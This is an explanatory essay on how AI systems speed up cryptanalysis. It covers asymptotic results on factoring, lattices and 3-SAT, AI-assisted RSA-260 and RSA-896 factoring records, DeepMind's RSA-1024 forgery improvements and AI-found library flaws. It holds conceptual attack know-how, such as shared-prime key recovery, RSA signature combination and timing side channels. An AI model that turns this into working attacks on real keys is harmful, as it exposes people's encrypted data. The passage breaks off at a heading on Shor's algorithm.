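If models are best at recombining known results, AI should help attackers most against young schemes whose relevant results are scattered across many papers. This help should decline as researchers use the same models to search the same literature, because the number of unconnected results is limited. An attacker would then have an advantage only until someone else made the same connection. Public-key schemes seem more exposed to this than ciphers such as AES, because they depend on mathematical structures that people have proved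 many theorems about for other reasons.

If AI helps attackers by being persistent, the amount it helps would depend more on their budget. People rarely continue after 200 failed variants, partly because a researcher's career depends on publishing results, but an agency can run as many searches as it can afford. At $100,000 each, $100 million would buy a thousand searches of this size, though an unknown share would fail. The prompts also show that AI may have failed earlier partly because it didn't try, so those failures are weaker evidence that a cipher is strong.

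AI models that could produce new ideas would be a more serious threat, because the slow pace of past discoveries would no longer be a good guide to how long a scheme will last. Evidence from July 2026 suggests that this ability is limited. In the benchmark *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), models found an elementary attack on the signature scheme AIMer but failed in the cases that required the new framework human researchers had devised.

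Later attacks by academic groups are hard to use as evidence for or against AI's ability to find attacks. *Full-Key Recovery and Forgery from One MQOM v2.1 Signature* (August 2026) describes an attack on MQOM, another of the nine candidates in NIST's third round. The attacker turns one ordinary signature into an equation and solves it to recover the private key, using an estimated amount of computation below the benchmark for the scheme's category. Cryptanalysts were finding flaws in candidates at this stage long before AI could help them, so an attack like this is evidence of AI's ability only if its discoverers credit a model with finding it.

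## The difference between a theoretical and a practical break

The attacks on HAWK and AES came with concrete estimates of the computation they require. In October and November 2026, AI systems also produced several asymptotic results, which describe how the computation an attack requires grows as keys get longer. These results can change what cryptographers believe about a scheme without making any key in use easier to break. An attack whose computation grows more slowly than another's will always require less once keys are long enough, but those keys may be too long for anyone to store.

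### Growth rates

Suppose an attack has to solve a problem of size n, such as factoring an n-bit number. The attack takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^10. It takes exponential time if adding a fixed amount to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2^n or 2^(n/20). It takes quasi-polynomial time if the number of steps is n raised to an exponent that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. It takes subexponential time if the number of steps is 2 raised to an exponent that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. Subexponential attacks include quasi-polynomial ones as well as attacks that are barely faster than exponential.

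| Growth | Example | Steps at n = 256 | Steps at n = 2,048 | Steps at n = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^10 | 2^80 | 2^110 | 2^200 |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | 2^64 | 2^121 | 2^400 |
| Subexponential | 2^√n | 2^16 | 2^45 | 2^1,024 |
| Exponential | 2^(n/20) | 2^13 | 2^102 | 2^52,429 |

At a million bits the four examples come in the expected order, with the polynomial attack fastest, but at 256 bits the order is reversed and the polynomial attack is slowest.

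IlSoftware.it applies the same point to RSA-2048. A factoring method that took n^10 steps for an n-bit key would need 2,048^10 steps, or about 1.3 × 10^33. At 10^18 steps a second, this would take about 41 million years. The method would still be roughly 100 times faster than the best one known. It would also make longer keys much less useful, because doubling the key to 4,096 bits would slow it by a factor of only 1,024, compared with about 2^40 for the best known method. Cryptographers would therefore want to replace RSA even if nobody could run the new method.

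### Google's factoring proof

Factoring methods are usually described in L-notation, which covers the whole range from polynomial to exponential. If N is the number to factor, then, leaving out smaller terms,

L[a, c] = exp(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1−a))

This is (ln N)^c when a = 0, which is polynomial in the length of N, and N^c when a = 1, which is exponential. For large enough N, a smaller a therefore gives a shorter running time, whatever c is. For RSA-2048, ln N is about 1,420 and ln ln N is about 7.26.

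The best known method, the number field sieve, takes an estimated L[1/3, 1.92] steps. For RSA-2048 this gives 2^117 steps, close to NIST's figure of 112 bits. But nobody has proved the estimate, which assumes that the numbers the sieve generates split into small primes about as often as random numbers of the same size. The best bound without such assumptions was L[1/2, 1], which Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved for another method in 1992.

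On 25 November 2026, Google published a 54-page paper that claims to prove a bound with a = 1/3. Its Cogentic system, which coordinates agents based on the Gemini 4 model, produced the proof. Some agents construct arguments and others check them for errors (Exame, 2026). Google reports that nobody intervened after the first prompt. The algorithm makes random choices, so its running time varies, but any factors it returns are correct. Google also reports a complete proof in Lean, but it had not released the files when it published the paper.

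Exame gives the new bound as L[1/3, 105]. The 105 could be 10^5 with its superscript lost, and the article's remark that the constant is high fits either value, so the table below includes both. The table also includes a method that uses no randomness, from *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026).

| Method | Basis | Growth | Steps for RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
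| Trial division | Proven | about N^(1/2) | 2^1,024 |
| Quadratic-image sieving | Proven, no random choices | slightly below N^(1/5) | 2^408 |
| Lenstra and Pomerance | Proven | L[1/2, 1] | 2^146 |
| Number field sieve | Estimated | L[1/3, 1.92] | 2^117 |
| Cogentic, if c = 105 | Claimed proof | L[1/3, 105] | 2^6,382 |
| Cogentic, if c = 10^5 | Claimed proof | L[1/3, 10^5] | about 2^6,080,000 |

So even with the smaller constant, the new bound is far worse for RSA-2048 than trying every possible divisor. It is better only for numbers longer than about 45,000 bits.

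It starts to beat the 1992 bound where the two exponents are equal, which is when ln N / ln ln N = c^6. If c = 105, N has to be about 6 × 10^13 bits long, which is 30 billion times the length of an RSA-2048 key and would fill about 7.6 terabytes. At that length, either method would need around 2^52,000,000 steps. If c = 10^5, the crossover is at about 10^32 bits.

The new bound is never lower than the estimate for the number field sieve, because both have a = 1/3 and the sieve has a much smaller constant. Cogentic's algorithm therefore doesn't help an attacker. The proof would matter to mathematicians because it would give firmer support to part of what they believe about factoring. It wouldn't reassure defenders, because it sets only an upper limit on how long factoring takes. The actual time may be much lower, as it apparently is for the number field sieve.

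### Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices

Anthropic's result of 30 November concerns the pattern of shifted rows that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The ring degree, n, is the length of a row within one block of the table of coefficients. The rank, k, is the number of blocks along each side in the simplest case, where the table is square. ML-KEM-512 has n = 256 and k = 2, which gives 512 unknowns, and ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 have ranks of 3 and 4. *Beyond LWE* treats this structure as a middle case between Ring-LWE, where k = 1 and a single pattern covers the whole table, and plain LWE, where n = 1 and there is no pattern.

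ML-KEM keeps n at 256 in every version partly because it transmits a 256-bit secret, one bit per coefficient. With n fixed, adding blocks raises the security level, and all three versions can use the same fast code for multiplying blocks. ML-DSA also keeps n at 256 and adds blocks.

The most practical attacks ignore the pattern, as the security engineer Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains. They treat a structured lattice as if it were a general one, and their cost grows exponentially with the total number of unknowns. Anthropic's attack uses the pattern and needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as

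n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k, and factors polynomial in the size of the input are left out. If k stays fixed while n grows, this is quasi-polynomial. If n stays at 256 and k grows, log n is a constant and the cost is exponential in some power of k. ML-KEM and ML-DSA grow in the second way, so the result does not promise a speedup even for much larger versions of these schemes, provided that they are built like the current ones.

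If poly(k) and all the omitted factors were 1, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 operations against n = 256. But the group, a panel of 21 cryptographers formed during the rumours that preceded publication, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. The group made assumptions favourable to the attacker and used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. For the cost to exceed 2^1000, the omitted factors must together make the exponent at least 16 times larger than in the simplified formula. NIST's benchmark for ML-KEM-512 is 2^143 logic gates, so on this estimate the new attack needs at least 2^850 times as many operations.

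Some reports mistook the number of operations for the amount of hardware. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes the figure as the number of quantum bits, or qubits, the computer would need, and notes that such a machine would require more atoms than the observable universe contains. But a computer can perform many operations on the same qubits, just as a laptop reuses its memory. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, puts the number of reliable qubits needed in the billions. That is far more than anyone has built, but the number of operations is the larger obstacle. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, correctly gives the requirement as at least a 302-digit number of operations, which matches 2^1000.

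Anthropic tried to extend the attack to deployed schemes and failed. It still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, but it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company calling the result "a limited signal" that more weaknesses may exist. Ryan adds that FN-DSA, the standard based on Falcon, belongs to the same family. Its ring degree is 512 or 1,024, and the review group's published estimate does not cover it.

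The other three papers support unstructured lattices, such as those behind FrodoKEM. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Such links between problems can strengthen a scheme's foundations, as Regev's theorem did for learning with errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group agrees that the papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better quantum attack on these lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes that use either kind of lattice.

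Earlier quantum claims about lattices give some reason for caution. Chen's 2024 attack failed, and Daniel Simon's claim of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm failed in August 2026. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that the algorithm discards information it needs, so no better analysis could fix it. Anthropic's result has support that neither Chen's nor Simon's had. Several members of the review group had the drafts for two weeks, and Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published a Lean version of the main claims.

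### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, AI systems had produced a more surprising asymptotic result about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each mentioning at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods existed, but their exponents were still fixed fractions of n. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that the exponent of any method must be at least some fixed fraction of n. Computer scientists have used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems have no fast solution.

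OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

As n grows, the fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. The O also hides a constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is still 1 at n = 65,536, so the algorithm saves nothing over trying every choice. The exponent doesn't halve until n reaches 2^256, which is not far below the number of atoms in the observable universe.

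The actual constants are worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be for Anthropic's method to beat the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, the published version needs about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2^420, still too many to write down. For 3-SAT in general, the improved method needs about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin wrote the preprint with Claude's help, but reports that two other researchers, Tulsyan and Szeider, independently obtained matching figures for the original algorithm.

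The proofs have passed some checks, but no verdict is available from the planned outside review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to organise an independent review, but warned that their involvement was not a certification. In November, researchers still described the result differently. Brunner and colleagues treated the hypothesis as false, whereas *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the preprints "claim to refute" it. The result is probably correct,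 because there are two separate algorithms and a Lean proof, and outsiders have worked through the details.

If so, theorists can still keep many conclusions based on ETH. Brunner and colleagues show that these follow, with slightly smaller exponents, from a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. That hypothesis rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent from n to a fixed lower power, such as n^0.9, and neither new algorithm does this. An algorithm that did would be more worrying for cryptography. At n = 1,000, for example, n^0.9 is about 500, which would halve the number of bits of security if the constants were small.

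The refutation has also led to attacks on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions recent "slightly subexponential-time" attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result. These run on ordinary computers and are separate from Anthropic's quantum attack. An attacker can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT formula, but the translation can easily cancel the saving. If it turns n unknowns into n log n variables, the exponent grows by a factor of log n, while the algorithm reduces it by a factor of less than √log n. Structured lattices are probably easier to attack because describing one takes about n numbers, compared with n² for an unstructured lattice, so the formula can be much shorter.

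An attack that uses OpenAI's algorithm as a subroutine also inherits its constants. Majdoddin cites Szeider's finding that the main version only performs exhaustive search on problems with fewer than about 2^(10.9 billion) variables. The lattice attacks should therefore have no effect on keys of any practical length, unless someone finds a more direct way to use the same idea.

But slightly subexponential attacks on lattice problems do not depend on the refutation. In *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, Lin and Vasudevan (2026) proved that a variant of a 2015 method by Kirchner and Fouque solves some versions of learning with errors in 2^O(n / ln ln n) steps on an ordinary computer, where n is the number of unknowns. Their main advance is that the proof requires only slightly more equations than unknowns, whereas earlier proofs required on the order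 of n log n, and a public key supplies few equations. However, ln ln n is only 1.9 for 768 unknowns and 5.4 for 10^100 unknowns, so the hidden constant could easily outweigh the gain at any realistic size.

### Whether asymptotic attacks become practical

The review group thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to Anthropic's quantum attack in the near future, but leaves open whether they will make real keys easier to break. There is good precedent for taking a quasi-polynomial attack seriously. In June 2013, Barbulescu, Gaudry, Joux and Thomé announced one on discrete logarithms in number systems whose size is a power of a small prime, such as 2. Some cryptographic schemes relied on these systems. Within a year, other researchers used related techniques to solve the problem in a system of 2^4,404 elements, which its proponents had rated at 128 bits of security. The computation took about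 52,000 core-hours, or roughly $2,600 at 5 cents per core-hour. In 2019, a quasi-polynomial method itself helped solve a case with 2^30,750 elements. Neither breakthrough carried over to ordinary elliptic curves or to discrete logarithms modulo a large prime.

The number field sieve also took only a few years to become useful. John Pollard proposed the idea in 1988, and others soon extended it to general numbers. Its estimated running time falls below L[1/2, 1], the estimate for its main rival, the quadratic sieve, at about 413 bits (124 digits). Researchers factored a 129-digit challenge number with the quadratic sieve in 1994 and a 130-digit one with the number field sieve in 1996. The estimated crossover is so close to these sizes partly by luck, since the formulas omit smaller terms. But researchers could see early on that it was near the sizes people were trying to factor.

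Fast matrix multiplication is the best-known counterexample. The method taught in schools multiplies two n-by-n tables in about n^3 steps. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reduced this to about n^2.376 in work published in 1990, and later researchers lowered the exponent further. Programmers still use the school method or Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, which takes about n^2.81 steps, because the methods with lower exponents are faster only on tables too large to occur in practice. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms. They are probably much more common than people would guess from the famous successes, because few people remember an attack that never became practical.

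Even rapid progress on a proven bound may not bring a practical attack closer. For finding the shortest vector in an n-dimensional lattice, *Solving the Shortest Vector Problem* (Gao, Feng and Hu, 2026) lowered a 2015 bound of about 2^n to about 2^(0.7314n). *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* (2026) already cites exponents of 0.5596n and n/2. These results don't show that lattices are less secure in practice, because the methods cryptographers use to choose key sizes have a lower estimated exponent, about 0.292n. As with factoring, people already assume that attacks will run faster than anyone has proved.

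AI should make asymptotic attacks improve faster. Majdoddin's preprint, dated 30 October, four days after OpenAI's announcement, had already reduced one crossover from 2^33,858 to 2^420. But he also argues that better constants would not close the remaining gap. He proves, under a simplified model of the computation required, that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. A practical version would need a different kind of construction.

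No comparable barrier is known for the quantum lattice attack. Its growth rate would make it fast enough at n = 256 if the omitted factors were small, so ML-KEM's security against it depends on those factors staying large. To match the benchmark for ML-KEM-512, researchers would have to cut the exponent from more than 1,000 to about 143. They might do this by finding a more efficient way to handle rank 2, even if the attack remained impractical at higher ranks. Higher security levels have higher ranks, which is partly why the group's advice to use the highest level an application can support makes sense.

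Experts disagree about how much weight to give this possibility. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth. Aaronson worried that technology would eventually exploit the weakness, given how quickly AI is making discoveries in mathematics. The published estimates support Vaikuntanathan's view of the current attack, but they cannot rule out the undiscovered attacks that concern Aaronson.

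## Cheaper code for known attacks, and flaws in implementations

AI can also help an attacker without new mathematics, by reducing the computation an old attack needs or by finding mistakes in the software that encrypts the data. In September 2026 two engineers factored the largest RSA challenge numbers so far, using code that AI had helped to write. Both used the number field sieve, the best factoring method known.

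### How the number field sieve works

The method looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to factor. For N = 1,649, dividing 41², 42² and 43² by N leaves remainders of 32, 115 and 200. None of these is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, 114² and 80² also leave the same remainder. Their difference, (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194, is therefore a multiple of 1,649. The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

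The remainders 32 and 200 were easy to combine because their only prime factors are 2 and 5. The remainder 115 has a factor of 23, so it can't be used until another remainder with a factor of 23 is found. For an N with hundreds of digits, the remainders are so large that almost none of them split into small primes. The number field sieve avoids this problem by working with much smaller numbers, in four stages.

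1. **Polynomial selection.** The program looks for two polynomials that share a root modulo N. Each pair of whole numbers (a, b) then gives two values, one per polynomial. The pair is useful, and counts as a relation, if both values split into small primes. Polynomials with small values produce relations more often, so a long search for good ones pays off later.
2. **Sieving.** The program collects relations. The values divisible by a given prime occur at regular intervals, so it can mark them without doing any division. It then tries to factor what is left of the most promising values. Machines can search different regions without communicating.
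3. **Linear algebra.** The program picks a set of relations in which every prime occurs an even number of times, so that their product is a square. This means solving an enormous system of equations in zeros and ones. Machines working on it together have to exchange results constantly.
4. **Square root.** The program takes the square roots and computes a greatest common divisor, as in the example. Each attempt has about an even chance of splitting N, and this stage is a small part of the total.

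Sieving takes most of the computing time. For RSA-250, the 250-digit number that held the previous record, *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) gives 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for the linear algebra, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. Sieving ten times faster would therefore have cut the total by 82%, compared with only 9% for eliminating the linear algebra entirely.

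Programmers had been moving parts of this work to graphics processors (GPUs) for years. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes an early GPU program that factored the numbers left over from sieving, while ordinary processors did the sieving itself, which needs a lot of memory. A GPU version can cost more, though. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) runs the quadratic sieve, an older factoring method, entirely on GPUs. It factored the 150-digit RSA-150 in 303 GPU-hours, whereas the best earlier run with that method took 11,664 core-hours. An attacker would get the answer in about half a day instead of four days, but would pay about $1,060 instead of $580, at $3.50 per GPU-hour and 5 cents per core-hour.

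### Two records in 16 days

On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260", which anyone could confirm with one division. His technical account, published six days later, showed that he had used AI, although Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* had reported that he apparently had not.

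Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises the account. Lu started from CADO-NFS, an open-source program for the number field sieve, and moved the sieving and linear algebra to GPUs. Cognition's Devin agents helped write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the computation. Polynomial selection took 643 GPU-days, sieving 3,813 and linear algebra 467. Sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the resulting matrix had about 656 million rows.

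Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 next. (The 896 counts bits, while the 260 in RSA-260 counts decimal digits.) *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis used idle GPUs, and Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* reports that Claude helped him adapt CADO-NFS to run on them. His computation took ten days, so it must have begun by about the day Lu published his method, and Weis probably didn't build his code from Lu's description.

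| | RSA-250 | RSA-260 | RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 829 bits | 862 bits | 896 bits |
| Year | 2020 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Computation | 2,700 core-years | 13.5 GPU-years | about 30 GPU-years |
| Duration | several months | about two weeks | 10 days, on up to 2,048 GPUs |
| Approximate cost | $1.2 million at 5 cents per core-hour | $414,000 (Lu's estimate) | $920,000 at Lu's price per GPU-hour |
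| AI's part | none | GPU code, tuning, organising the runs | help with moving the code to GPUs |

Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation. On ordinary processors that would be 8,100 core-years, or about $3.6 million at 5 cents per core-hour. Lu's run cost about a ninth of that, which is close to his own estimate that his sieving was about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods.

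It is harder to say how much of the saving is due to AI. Some of it comes from better GPUs, and skilled programmers could have written the code without AI. Of the four costs, AI mainly reduced the cost of building. That made it worthwhile to write much better code, which reduced the cost of running. Neither engineer claims to have found a faster algorithm. The uplift is largest for an attacker who has GPUs but no specialists in programming them, and smallest for an intelligence agency that already employs such specialists and may have had similar code for years.

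People with less money are also gaining access to these techniques. NFS@Home (2026), a volunteer computing project hosted at Cal State Fullerton, offers a GPU sieving program and has begun testing a version for recent Apple computers.

### From 896 to 2,048 bits

The usual estimate for the number field sieve, L[1/3, 1.92], gives about 2^82 steps for RSA-896 and 2^117 for RSA-2048, a ratio of about 35 billion. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, uses slightly different equations and puts RSA-2048 at roughly ten billion times the work of RSA-260, which is a little more favourable to the attacker. The usual formula is only approximate, but it works well for numbers of similar size. It predicts that RSA-896 would take 2.6 times the work of RSA-260, and the actual ratio was about 2.2.

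The table scales up Weis's 30 GPU-years and prices them at Lu's $3.50 per GPU-hour.

| Gain in code efficiency | RSA-1024 | RSA-2048 | Longest key for 30 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 GPU-years, $28 million | 1.1 trillion GPU-years, $32 quadrillion | 896 bits |
| Tenfold | 90 GPU-years, $2.8 million | 110 billion GPU-years, $3.2 quadrillion | about 980 bits |
| Hundredfold | 9 GPU-years, $280,000 | 11 billion GPU-years, $320 trillion | about 1,070 bits |

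So even with a hundredfold gain, breaking one RSA-2048 key would still cost several times the world's annual economic output. The code would have to become about 32 million times more efficient to bring the cost down to $1 billion. The estimate also leaves out memory. In theory, the matrix grows with the square root of the total work, so the one for RSA-2048 would have about 200 trillion rows. At 150 entries per row, as in Lu's matrix, and six bytes per entry, it would take up about 180 petabytes, and the program would have to read through it repeatedly.

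The speedup from better code is also limited. Once a GPU's arithmetic units are always busy, the only way to go faster is to do fewer operations, which means changing the algorithm. For a fixed algorithm and fixed hardware, this sets an upper bound on the speedup from better programming, though not on the speedup from a better algorithm. The bound on programming seems to be far below a factor of 32 million.

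At $28 million per key, a rich state could already afford to factor a few RSA-1024 keys, and if the cost fell tenfold, many companies could too. According to Rzeczpospolita, Weis thinks his result shows that organisations with large data centres are increasingly able to attack keys of this size. Most systems stopped using them years ago, but someone who recorded traffic in the 2000s may still want to read it. Browsers then often encrypted each session's secret with the web server's long-lived RSA key, so factoring one key would let an attacker decrypt every recorded session that depended on it.

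### Google DeepMind and RSA-1024

An attacker may not need to factor an RSA key to forge signatures. Cryptographers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria demonstrated this with an attack that became public around the start of October 2026. It relies on a property of RSA: multiplying the signatures on two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by the modulus gives the signature on their product. In the toy scheme with modulus 33 and private exponent 7, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 5 is 14. Multiplying 29 by 14 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 10, which is the correct signature on 2 × 5 = 10. Someone with signatures on enough well-chosen numbers can therefore combine them into new signatures. The attack uses a 2007 variant of the number field sieve to make such combinations possible for any target.

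Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the attack on a 1,024-bit RSA key takes about 2^65 operations, or 1,380 core-years, while factoring the key takes 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. The attacker first needs temporary access to a device or service that applies the private key to raw numbers. Ordinary signature software never does this because it first adds padding, a fixed or random pattern that fills out the block, but some security hardware and privacy services do. Against Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people prove they are not bots without identifying themselves, the attack would require about 2^43 tokens, comparable to the number Cloudflare handles in a day.

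For longer keys, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack would take 2^90 operations at 2,048 bits and 2^119 at 4,096 bits. Scaling up the 1,024-bit run gives about 46 billion core-years for a 2,048-bit key, or $20 trillion at 5 cents per core-hour. That is still impractical, but about 1,600 times cheaper than the extrapolated price of factoring the same key on GPUs. The cryptographers wrote all their code by hand and used neither AI nor GPUs. One of them, Nadia Heninger, said using both would "almost certainly" reduce the cost further.

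*Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes two improvements that Google DeepMind's AI agents found, which the company announced in November. The first concerns signatures with fixed padding. If the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more, forging a signature is no harder than without padding. The agents' algorithm improves on the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. The implementation needed 3.5 times less processor time, and less than a thousandth of the computation needed to factor the key.

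The article doesn't specify what the 3.5 and the 1,600 are relative to. They are consistent if the 3.5 is relative to the cryptographers' earlier attack and the 1,600 is relative to factoring. Dividing the earlier attack's 1,380 core-years by 3.5 gives about 390, and dividing factoring's 500,000 to 1,000,000 by 1,600 gives about 310 to 630. On that reading, the cost of forging these padded signatures fell from at least $220 million to roughly $170,000. The factor of 1,600 then comes mostly from avoiding factoring, which people had already found a way to do for unpadded signatures. The agents extended that approach to a kind of padding that was supposed to prevent it.

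The attacker must control half of the block, which limits the damage. In the most common padded format with a 256-bit hash, only a quarter of a 1,024-bit block varies, and an attacker can't choose the hash freely. These figures don't support the article's title, which translates as "Outdated encryption cracked in seconds".

DeepMind's second improvement applies to batch factoring, in which an attacker factors many keys of the same length and shares part of the work between them. It makes each additional 1,024-bit key 30 times cheaper to factor than earlier batch methods did. At the GPU prices above, each key after the first would cost at most about $900,000, even if those earlier methods saved nothing over factoring each key separately. This helps an agency that wants to break thousands of old keys much more than it helps an agency with a single target.

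Both improvements are primarily algorithmic, unlike the September records, though the 3.5-fold saving in processor time may include some engineering. Credit is harder to divide between AI and people, because the agents worked with researchers from UC San Diego and Inria, the two institutions behind the October attack, and specialists supervised the checking. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes the work as a collaboration with cryptographers and notes that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The result is good evidence that AI can quickly extend a new attack when experts in that attack direct it, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do without such experts.

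### When the mathematics holds but the software fails

An attacker who can exploit a mistake in the encryption software doesn't need to solve a hard mathematical problem. Some mistakes are ordinary programming errors. The Heartbleed bug, discovered in 2014, was a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use for encryption. Anyone could ask a vulnerable server to send back a short message, overstate the message's length, and receive whatever lay next to it in memory, sometimes including private keys.

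Weak random numbers can be just as damaging. Suppose two devices generate the RSA moduli 1,649 = 17 × 97 and 1,717 = 17 × 101. With large primes, each modulus would be hard to factor on its own, but anyone could find the shared prime, here 17, by computing the moduli's greatest common divisor. This takes a fraction of a second even for 2,048-bit keys. In 2012 Heninger and colleagues scanned the internet and obtained the private keys of about 0.5% of the secure web servers they found, largely because of shared primes. Many were routers and similar devices that generated their keys just after being switched on, before they had collected enough randomness. A mistake in Debian's version of OpenSSL between 2006 and 2008 was even more damaging. It left only 32,768 possible keys for each type of key and machine, which is 15 bits of security regardless of key length.

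Software can also reveal a key through its running time, power consumption or other physical effects, which cryptographers call side channels. A simple RSA program goes through the private exponent bit by bit, squaring a number each time and doing an extra multiplication when the bit is 1. An attacker who measures enough of these operations precisely can work out the bits. Careful programmers avoid this by writing code that takes the same time whatever the key is, but this is easy to get wrong. Some early software for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, contained a division that took longer for some secret values than for others on certain processors. Researchers recovered keys from the timing without solving the underlying lattice problem.

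AI models are well suited to looking for such mistakes because they can read large amounts of code and can often confirm a suspected flaw by running a test. Anthropic reports that before Claude Mythos Preview began to look for mathematical attacks, it found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all of them errors in how programmers had implemented the algorithms. Anthropic's announcement gives neither a count nor confirmation from the libraries' maintainers, so it is only rough evidence of what the model can do.

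OpenSSL provides firmer evidence. In January 2026 its maintainers released fixes for twelve flaws and credited all twelve discoveries to researchers at AISLE, a company that uses AI to search code. The maintainers rated one flaw as high in severity. Most of the others could at worst crash a program, which doesn't expose any data. One flaw affected encryption directly and could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted when a program used a rarely chosen encryption mode in a particular way. So the number of flaws in a cryptographic library is much larger than the number of ways to read someone's messages.

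These discoveries still provide more immediate uplift than the attack on seven-round AES. OpenSSL's developers and many outside researchers had examined its code for decades, so finding new flaws was hard. And an attacker can usually exploit a software flaw with very few resources, whereas no one can collect the 2^105 chosen plaintexts that the AES attack needs.

### Why limits on cryptanalysis do not protect the data

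Suppose someone proved that an attacker with AI has at most a 0.1% chance of breaking the ciphers in a messaging app. If the same attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in the app's code, the chance of reading the messages is at least 20%. In general,

P(reads the data) ≤ P(breaks the mathematics) + P(exploits the software) + P(gets in some other way)

The last term covers everything from stealing an unlocked phone to bribing an employee. An upper bound on the first term helps in deciding whether to replace a cipher, but it gives no upper bound on the total. Even the one-time pad, where the first term is zero, failed when the people printing the pads made mistakes.

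Maintainers can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but Anthropic warns that models now find bugs faster than people can verify and fix them, and some devices never receive updates. An attacker could also use AI to compare a library before and after a fix, identify the flaw, and exploit it against anyone who has not yet updated.

The flaws also differ in how much they endanger recorded traffic. Heartbleed and timing attacks require a running system, and they help an attacker read old recordings only if they expose a long-lived key that still decrypts them. Weak random numbers are worse because the attacker needs only the recordings. If a device chose its keys from a small set in 2026, anyone who recorded its traffic can search that set in 2040, and no later update will make the recordings safe.

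## Quantum computers and how AI changes their cost

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes even if the software that uses them had no flaws. Shor's algorithm, the method for doing this, dates from 1994, but nobody has built a machine that can run it on a real key. AI could make such an attack possible sooner by reducing the computation it needs or by helping engineers build the hardware. So far there is much better evidence for the first.

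### What Shor's algorithm does

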